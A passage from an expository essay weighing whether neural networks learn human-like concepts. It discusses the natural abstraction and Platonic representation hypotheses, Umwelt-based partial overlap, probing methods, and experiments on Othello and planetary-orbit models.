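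This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis a weaker guide to present systems. Whenever two networks fail to share a concept, a defender can answer that one of them was not capable enough. The hypothesis would be seriously undermined only if broadly capable learners with different goals formed different concepts, and AISafety.info notes that there are no data on generally superhuman systems. People are limited learners too. If they use only some of the natural concepts, a more capable network could have all of theirs, plus many that they lack.

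Some human concepts may not be natural abstractions. The concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" probably also depends on human instincts and the history of particular cultures. According to AISafety.info, ancient Athenian virtue ethics, for example, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction. Wentworth is much more confident about the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than about human values themselves.

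### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the events that produced the data. They draw on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on the wall. They compare photographs and sentences to the shadows, and the events that produced them to the objects. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the group, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

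Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Every task and every training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten.
- Large networks can compute more functions than small ones, so if there is a best solution, two large networks are more likely to both come close to it.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

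The argument depends on the preference for simplicity because, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, two networks can compute the same function while working differently inside. The trained skull network is a difficult case for the argument because it could have represented the tidy solution but learned a messy one. However, it had only one picture to reproduce, so it was not under pressure from many tasks. The experiment with more skulls that Kumar and colleagues proposed would add that pressure.

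### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be for an idealised contrastive learner. Such a learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that came from unrelated moments. It represents each observation a as a list of numbers f(a), and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training pushes this score toward the logarithm of the odds that the two observations occurred close together.

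By Bayes' rule, these odds depend on the share of genuine pairs in the training data and on how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. The best possible score is therefore

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is positive when two things occur together more often than chance would predict and negative when they occur together less often. The constant c is the same for every pair.

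A hypothetical world contains ten equally common things in five couples, such as dog and leash or boat and anchor. Of all pairs of neighbouring observations, 2% are "dog, then leash", 4% are "dog, then another dog", and 0.5% are "dog, then boat". Each of the other seven things also follows a dog in 0.5% of pairs. If observations were unrelated, each combination would make up 1% of pairs. The example assumes that two thirds of the training pairs are genuine and uses base-2 logarithms, so c = 1.

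| Pair | Share of neighbouring pairs | Share expected by chance | PMI | Odds that the pair is genuine | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog, dog | 4% | 1% | 2 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| dog, leash | 2% | 1% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| dog, boat | 0.5% | 1% | −1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

A learner can reach these scores exactly. It could represent the dog as (1, 1, 1, 0) and the leash as (1, 1, 0, 1), both followed by zeros, and give each of the other pairs its own four places further along the list. The dot product of dog and leash is then 2, that of dog with itself is 3, and that of dog and boat is 0.

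Suppose each thing always produces one kind of photograph and one word. The photographs then occur together exactly as often as the words do, so the table is the same for both. A learner that saw only photographs would arrive at the same similarities as one that saw only words. Their individual numbers might differ, but both would place dogs closer to leashes than to boats.

The one-to-one match is the strongest assumption in the derivation. If a language had a single word for dogs and leashes, that word would follow itself in 12% of pairs, against 4% by chance, which gives a PMI of about 1.6. The photographs give two separate values, 2 and 1, which a learner could not recover from the text. The derivation also assumes that the world consists of discrete events, that the learner has enough data and finds the best solution, and that the co-occurrences are regular enough for lists of numbers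 to reproduce them. Language models mostly predict the next word and do not compare pairs, but Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrences. They present PMI as one candidate for the shared representation.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text can't always convey the same information. A photograph can't convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and perhaps no description can convey a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, language models' representations were closer to those of vision models when the captions were longer and more detailed. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised three of the paper's four authors, finds the main evidence unconvincing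 for a related reason. He told Quanta Magazine that the captions and pictures used to produce it contained very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Even on those pictures, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, although it rose with the models' capability.

### A statistic of what?

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but objects to the word "Platonic". It points out that the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic and does not require an ideal reality behind the data. It proposes a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions and pictures go with words because of what people do with both. On that reading, the shared representation reflects human practice at a particular time and will change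 as the practice changes.

Part of this disagreement is verbal. Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean the joint probability of the events that generate the data, and they even suggest that this distribution is itself the Platonic reality. But what a network learns depends on which events get into the data. In many countries dogs spend most of their lives without a leash, and if people there mostly photograph dogs on walks, a network trained on those photos will associate dogs with leashes more strongly than it should. Two networks trained on the same photo-sharing sites would share this association, so their agreement would partly reflect what people choose to photograph, as well as what dogs are like.

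Huh and colleagues extend the argument for convergence from networks to brains. They argue that brains face the same problem as networks, extracting the structure behind images, sounds and text, and so should reach similar solutions. To illustrate this, they arranged colours by how often they occur within a few pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately by how two language models represented 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched one based on how different the colours look to people. The pixel result is more interesting because nobody had labelled the colours. But people still influenced the data, since they chose what to photograph, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to those ranges of light.

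### The same features in different networks

Olah and colleagues arrived at the idea of convergence by studying individual neurons. *Zoom In* (2020), their article describing the dog-head detector, made three speculative claims about vision networks. The third, universality, is that different networks form similar features and similar circuits, which are the groups of connected neurons that compute those features. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers with different designs. If universality held widely, researchers could catalogue features once and consult the catalogue when studying each new network, much as chemists use the periodic table.

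All four networks also had a high-low frequency detector, which responds when one side of a small region is full of fine detail and the other is smooth, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. Hardly anyone had a concept for this before, but it can be explained in a sentence. So different networks can learn the same feature even when it is not part of ordinary human thought, and people may still understand it easily once they find it.

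The obvious objection is that the networks were too much alike. All four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and all had learned to classify photographs. Similar designs and data might produce similar features even if nothing about the world required them. One reply comes from experiments that Huh and colleagues cite, in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained on a different collection of photographs, and the hybrid still worked well. But early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. That makes it harder to argue from universality to human-like concepts, because early layers mostly detect edges and textures, and concepts such as "dog" appear later.

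### Concepts that come with the data

None of these theories is needed to explain why a network might learn the concept "dog" from captions. Every caption that mentions a dog records somebody's decision to call the animal a dog, and a network that predicts captions well has to predict those decisions. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, has a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. A classifier that does well on it must tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. It learns this distinction because dog breeders make it, though there is no special reason in physics to do so.

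Carlsmith expects language models to acquire many human-like representations early in training because text contains more information about a concept than labels do. Training on labels rewards a network for identifying the right cases, while training on a story about a dog also rewards it for predicting barking and muddy paws, which brings it closer to using the concept as people do.

The weak point of the argument from human-made data is that a network can predict human labels without using human concepts. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will be right as long as the wolves in its photographs stand in snow and the huskies don't. Defenders can answer that such shortcuts fail as the data become more varied and include huskies in snow. This reply relies on the same pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues describe, so the argument from human-made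 data depends partly on theirs.

The argument from human-made data and the natural abstraction hypothesis both predict that a language model will have a concept of trees, so evidence from language models cannot easily distinguish them. Their predictions differ for concepts that exist only by convention, such as "Tuesday", and for networks that learn from something other than human text and labels.

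| | Concept that the world makes useful, such as "tree" or "temperature" | Concept that people made up, such as "Tuesday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data made by people | Both arguments predict it | Only the argument from human-made data predicts it |
| Data from elsewhere | Only the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts it | Neither predicts it |

The most informative tests therefore use data that people have not shaped, but such data are hard to find. Even unlabelled photographs reflect human choices, because people decide where to point the camera and tend to centre their subject. The data used to train models of materials come closer. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently developed models of how atoms interact. The models represent an atom's surroundings in very similar ways and preserve the trends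 of the periodic table, which they did not learn from captions. However, models of this kind usually learn from quantum-mechanical calculations. If several of them learn from calculations that use the same approximations, their similarity may reflect those approximations as well as how atoms behave.

Companies increasingly supplement human data by training language models through trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The reward depends on the answer, not on whether a person would have reached it the same way. This weakens the argument that models will learn human-like concepts because they learn from human-made data, so the case for convergence depends more on the other arguments.

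## The view that the overlap is partial, and where the three views disagree

Hardly anyone believes that networks share all of our concepts or none of them, as the concessions by Yudkowsky and Soares and by Huh and colleagues show. To distinguish their view from the other two, proponents of partial overlap therefore have to specify which concepts networks share with people, and why.

### Overlapping Umwelten

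The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A tick perceives its surroundings through differences in temperature, and a bat through echoes. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they cannot see red.

Alexei Efros, who doubted the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that vision models and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick out another car in the same pose as the most similar. A language model that reads the caption may instead pick out a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose, and both choices are sensible. The paper's measurements compare models with each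 other, not with people.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Every learner represents what it can sense and has a use for, within the limits of its body or hardware. For a network, the main constraints are its training data, architecture and training objective. Two learners have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to find tumours will detect different features, and neither is a better model of the world. But learners can represent the same thing even if their constraints only partly overlap. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation provide very different information, but all can reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals may represent obstacles in some form.

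This explains why some concepts would be shared and others not. An image classifier trained on captioned photographs should have a concept of dogs much like ours, because dogs appear in the photographs and the captions mention them. People learn what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, but the classifier has to infer weight from size and appearance, so its nearest equivalent to "heavy" would probably include a foam boulder from a film set. The classifier may also recognise sweaters by their texture, which is of little use to people who see them from across a room.

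### Noise or a different purpose

If all good learners approach one best representation, any difference between them is a defect, and each learner may have its own defects. Researchers call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Bosch and colleagues instead expect the differences to be systematic, because they come from what each learner senses and does.

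Comparing where two networks disagree with people can distinguish these two expectations. Suppose two networks with the same design and training data each disagree with people on 20 out of 100 comparisons, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf or a mop. If the disagreements were independent noise, the networks would share only about 4 of them. If the disagreements came from the networks' shared constraints, they would mostly be the same 20. A defender of convergence could answer that the networks share disagreements because both learned from the same inadequate photographs. In that case, the shared disagreements should become fewer as the networks become more capable and their data more varied. Bosch and colleagues doubt that they would disappear, just as they doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would come to represent the world as people do.

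Much of their evidence comes from animals. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three, and migratory birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field. These cases only weakly challenge the convergence view, because Huh and colleagues already accept that learners with different information may differ. Differences among people are better evidence because people have roughly the same senses. Learning to read, for example, appears to produce a brain region specialised for written words. But readers have also had different training from people who never learned to read, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of goals.

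Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that started from different random weights, but these seem to count against their hypothesis. Two such networks can have the same data, architecture and objective, and therefore the same Umwelt, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why they differ. Underdetermination explains these differences better.

A more general problem is that the hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact. If two very different learners match, one can say their constraints overlapped at some deeper level, and if two similar learners don't match, one can say some constraint differed. Testing the hypothesis requires predicting in advance which changes in training will matter. Most networks in existing comparisons learned from photographs taken and labeled by people, and many have designs inspired by the human visual system. Bosch and colleagues therefore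 propose comparing networks trained on smells or echoes, or on data suited to other species. If they are right, a network trained on a bat's echoes should form representations more like a bat's than a person's, however capable it becomes.

The dispute with Wentworth is partly about whether there is only one natural set of abstractions. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the essay that introduced his project, accepts that natural abstractions are useful but doubts that only one set exists, because rival scientific schools can have competing theories of the same phenomenon. Even if several sets exist, a very large model might contain all of them. Bosch and colleagues consider this possibility, but predict that only parts of such a model would resemble any particular organism.

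### Human concepts, but not one per neuron

Freiesleben arrives at partial overlap by asking what a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It might use the shapes that define them, or other cues that people notice, such as shoelaces. It might also use a texture that people ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background in most shoe photographs. Engineers often take a network trained for one task, adjust it a little and use it successfully for another. This would not work if the network had learned only accidents of the first dataset. But this success doesn't show whether the network relies on shoelaces or texture, since either could help with the new task.

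Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. If so, a network could learn most human concepts and most of its concepts could still be ones people don't use. He does not say which concepts networks and people would share, so his account is less specific than the Umwelt hypothesis.

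He is more definite that networks do not store human concepts in single units. He examines evidence from network dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. A unit here is a set of neurons that apply the same filter across a picture. The method compares the region where a unit is most active with the region a person has marked as, for example, an airplane. It then scores the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

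Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues showed scored no more than 30%, and they counted any score above 4% as a match. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 30% means they share slightly under half of their area, and a score of 4% means they share about 8%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. These results suggest that concepts are spread across many units, as they would be in superposition, but the concepts could still be human ones.

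### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts. In their account, some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and some seem to belong to both, though they expect even the seemingly shared ones to differ on close inspection. On this version of the view, overlap is a matter of degree for each concept, so counting shared concepts would miss much of the difference.

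Some researchers propose coining new words for machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked how positive or negative a text was, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. The name makes it easy to assume that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind people that they still have to find out what the neuron responds to. A single word is also easier to use than a long description. Anyone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", but it would be awkward to build new expressions out of a paragraph describing a house.

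Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They used the word in prompts and adjusted only its vector until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved as before whenever the new word was absent.

Two of their three demonstrations taught Gemma a human concept. One new word made it follow instructions about length more often, and another made its answers more varied. In the third, the researchers tried to learn a concept from Gemma. They had it score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scoring. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. In the example they print, a request for a tiramisu recipe,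 the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal. So ordinary English could already describe much of what the new word had captured.

One objection to coining new words for a model's concepts is that long descriptions in existing words may be enough to convey them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues partly tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and single-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a second model condense its replies into an instruction, and used that in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the target behaviour, and the English instructions closed 83%. But people already have concepts of flattery and brevity, so it isn't surprising that English can describe them.

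More strangely, when the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Brevity is a human concept, though, and only the word's effect is unusual. A person might also reply curtly to such an odd request.

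The closest they came to a machine concept was "an answer that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer". Gemma gave suitable answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word for this concept, compared with 28% when it saw examples in the prompt instead. But it gave suitable answers 72% of the time with the word they had trained for short answers, so brevity may also account for much of this concept. The experiments show that new words can control a model, but not yet that they can teach people new concepts.

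Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people and machines appeared to share more concepts as machines approached human performance, but they expect the gap between their concepts to widen as machines surpass it. The argument from better prediction, which supports the alien view, leads to the same expectation. A widening gap would therefore count against convergence, but would not decide between the other two views.

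### What each view predicts

In its most testable form, the middle view is that networks and people share the concepts favored both by the networks' data, objectives and architecture and by human life. They should share broad categories more often than fine distinctions, and networks' differences from people should follow from differences in training and design. A mixture of human and non-human concepts would confirm this view only if it followed the predicted pattern.

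The table applies the three views to six disputed points. Few defenders of these views have made predictions this specific, so many entries extend their arguments to cases they do not discuss.

| Disputed point | Alien and opaque | Convergence | Partial overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do networks contain and use the concepts that probes find? | Networks often do not use these concepts, or use them only in some contexts. **Against:** changing one concept has the expected effect across many contexts. | Capable networks contain human concepts and use them. **Against:** deleting these concepts usually changes nothing. | Networks use the concepts that help with their training task and may carry others unused. **Against:** the training task makes no difference to which concepts they use. |
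| How much of a network's activity can people read as concepts? | Much of it remains unreadable, even with better tools. **Against:** readable features reproduce nearly all of the network's behaviour. | Better tools reveal mostly familiar concepts. **Against:** they reveal mostly unfamiliar ones. | Familiar concepts explain part of it, and the rest includes regular features that need new names. **Against:** the rest is only noise or familiar concepts. |
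| Do separately trained networks represent the world alike? | Networks with the same outputs often differ inside. **Against:** they match in detail despite different designs and data. | Similarity increases with capability, even between vision and language. **Against:** it stops increasing well short of a close match. | Similarity follows overlap in data and objectives, and is greatest for broad categories. **Against:** overlap in training makes no difference. |
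| Do networks group and compare things as people do? | Their comparisons differ from people's even when their labels agree. **Against:** they match people closely on unfamiliar cases. | The match improves with capability. **Against:** more capable networks match people no better, or worse. | They match on broad categories and share systematic differences elsewhere. **Against:** the differences vary at random between similar networks. |
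| Do networks rely on cues that people do not use? | Yes, and more capable networks still do. **Against:** the reliance disappears as networks improve. | These cues are shortcuts that fade with more varied data and tasks. **Against:** they persist despite much more variety. | They persist where training rewards them. **Against:** changing the data or objective does not change the cues. |
| Do systems that outperform people use concepts people lack? | Yes, and people may be unable to learn many of them. **Against:** familiar concepts and more calculation explain the advantage. | They mostly use familiar concepts, plus natural ones that people could learn. **Against:** experts cannot learn the new concepts. | They form new concepts mainly where their experience or goals differ from ours. **Against:** new concepts are just as common where these are the same. |

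Some of these tests bear on only part of a view. If attempts to read a network's activity worked poorly, that would support the claim that networks are opaque without refuting convergence. Close agreement between networks would weaken the argument from underdetermination, but not the argument based on the different senses, bodies and goals of humans and networks.

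## Whether networks contain and use the concepts that probes find

Much of the evidence that networks contain human concepts comes from probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activity. A successful probe supports the convergence view only if the network already contained the concept, rather than the probe learning it in training, and only if the network uses it. Researchers have tested these two conditions most thoroughly on narrow tasks, such as playing board games, predicting orbits and doing sums, where they know which concepts a person would use.

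### How a linear probe works

Researchers build a linear probe in four steps:

1. They run the network on inputs whose labels they know, and record the activity vector h at one layer.
2. The probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity plus a constant.
3. The researchers adjust the weights and constants until the correct labels get high scores.
4. They test the probe on inputs that it has not seen.

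In symbols, the probabilities that the probe gives to the labels are

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A contains the weights and b the constants. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and a probe has to tell nouns from verbs. The activity for "run" is (2, 0, 1) in "a long run" and (0, 2, 1) in "they run". After training, the probe might use the weights (1, −1, 0) for nouns and (−1, 1, 0) for verbs, with both constants at zero. The first "run" then scores 2 as a noun and −2 as a verb, so the probe gives "noun" a probability of e²/(e² + e⁻²), or 98%. For the second "run", the scores are reversed. The third neuron gets no weight because its activity is the same in both cases.

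When a property is a quantity, such as distance, rather than a label, the probe outputs a number, and researchers report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that R² can be high both in a network organised mainly around the property and in one where the property makes up only a small share of what the activity encodes. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, for example, a single neuron that tracked temperature would be enough for a perfect probe, even if the other 999 had nothing to do with temperature.

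### Testing probes with random labels

A probe can also perform computation that the network did not. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information needed to recognise a dog, so a powerful enough probe could learn to find dogs in them, but we would not say that the pixels represent dogs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input.

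Hewitt and Liang proposed checking probes against a control task with random labels. In the real task, the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as a preposition. No network would have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

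| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons was almost as accurate on random tags, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised many random tags.

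Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe that memorises.

If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe. This complicated the results of *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose own probing method scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, the method would have been the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

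Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probes. But the random labels have to account for any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied two language models' internal states during step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predicted which states would let a model recover the right answer when researchers copied them into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state was. The researchers therefore compared each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat the shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These margins are substantial, since guessing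 scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### From present to used

A selective probe still doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a feature may be easy to decode and yet not affect the output.

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the network gets worse at its task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes this test to Elazar and colleagues. If performance doesn't change, the network probably wasn't relying on that direction, though it might have a second copy of the concept elsewhere. If performance falls, the direction mattered, but perhaps for some reason other than the concept. A more demanding test is to change the concept from one value to another and check that the output changes to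 match. This requires knowing exactly what the output should become, which is easy in a board game.

### The Othello network

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Every move must trap at least one disc, so finding the legal moves requires knowing the colours of discs all over the board.

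Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "A4", and the model had to predict the next one. The data contained no description of the board, of which squares were neighbours, or of the discs' colours. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without the games that began with it. That model's error rate was still 0.02%.

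They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

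A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried different labels on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
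| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the first probe failed, suppose the network records m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when it is black's turn and t = −1 when it is white's.

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine (m = 1) | The disc is black | The disc is white |
| Yours (m = −1) | The disc is white | The disc is black |

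A linear probe can only compute um + vt + b for some numbers u, v and b. Its scores for the two black cases are u + v + b and −u − v + b, which add up to 2b. Its scores for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so it can't score both black cases higher than both white ones. It can still recognise empty squares. Over a whole game about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised these and guessed the colours of the discs would be right about 75% of the time, which is close to the real probe's accuracy.

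The network also uses this representation. Li and colleagues changed the activity until their probe classified one square as a different colour, and then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average after the change was 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it could not have memorised the right replies. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction made the network choose moves as if a disc had never been there. These results are level five evidence on Shi and colleagues' scale, because the interventions changed the network's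 behaviour as the researchers had predicted.

The network stored the board in a simple code, which looked complicated in 2022 because the researchers were describing the board in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". "Mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts, and arguably the more natural ones for a player who has to choose a move. So when a probe fails, the network may lack the concept, or the researchers may have tested for the wrong version of it. Nanda and colleagues add that even whether a representation is linear can depend on the observer. A neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects can be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

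Later work found the same thing in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that interventions worked about as well in a network with half as many layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the idea on seven families of language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and claims more direct evidence that these models learn the board.

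But the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the board is full and many of the remaining squares are legal, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. Changing the board representation in the second half of the game still changed the predicted moves, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have both a general representation of the board and some shortcuts. The shortcuts are consistent with the narrow rules Kumar and colleagues cited as evidence of fracture.

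### Whether the board helps with new tasks

A person can also use a concept they understand for new purposes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello networks can do the same by training them further on small, artificial tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and showed a network 100 labelled games. A network that used the concept of a board should then give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71).

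Networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, many of its drawings were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The partial-overlap view would predict this, because the network's earlier training had rewarded it for identifying legal moves, not for representing the board itself.

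Another result in the same paper makes the failure look less complete. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, one already trained to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Some of what it had learned about the board was therefore reusable. Random labels on 100 games may be a harsh test of this.

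### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next year. Newton's law applies to many other problems, such as falling objects and the tides.

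The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also took five samples of the transformer's force predictions on a larger collection of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

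Vafa and colleagues' experiment shows that a nearly perfect predictor of orbits had not learned Newton's law in a form that it could easily reuse. They also conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which seems stronger than the evidence. The five samples came from the predictions of a single network, and if those predictions follow no simple formula, the search will find a different bad formula for each sample.

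In a small test, the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and each model had to predict the force at the others. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues fed positions into the transformer. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The transformer therefore started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. It learned this only partly, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its representations of the bins, the R² for the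 true coordinate was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. These networks learned different physics depending on how much of the past their input covered.

| Positions visible to the network | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
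| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only the current and previous positions can't fit an ellipse, but it can work out the next position from those two and the force. A network given a hundred positions can fit the ellipse and continue the curve. The networks' methods resembled Newton's with two positions and Kepler's with a hundred.

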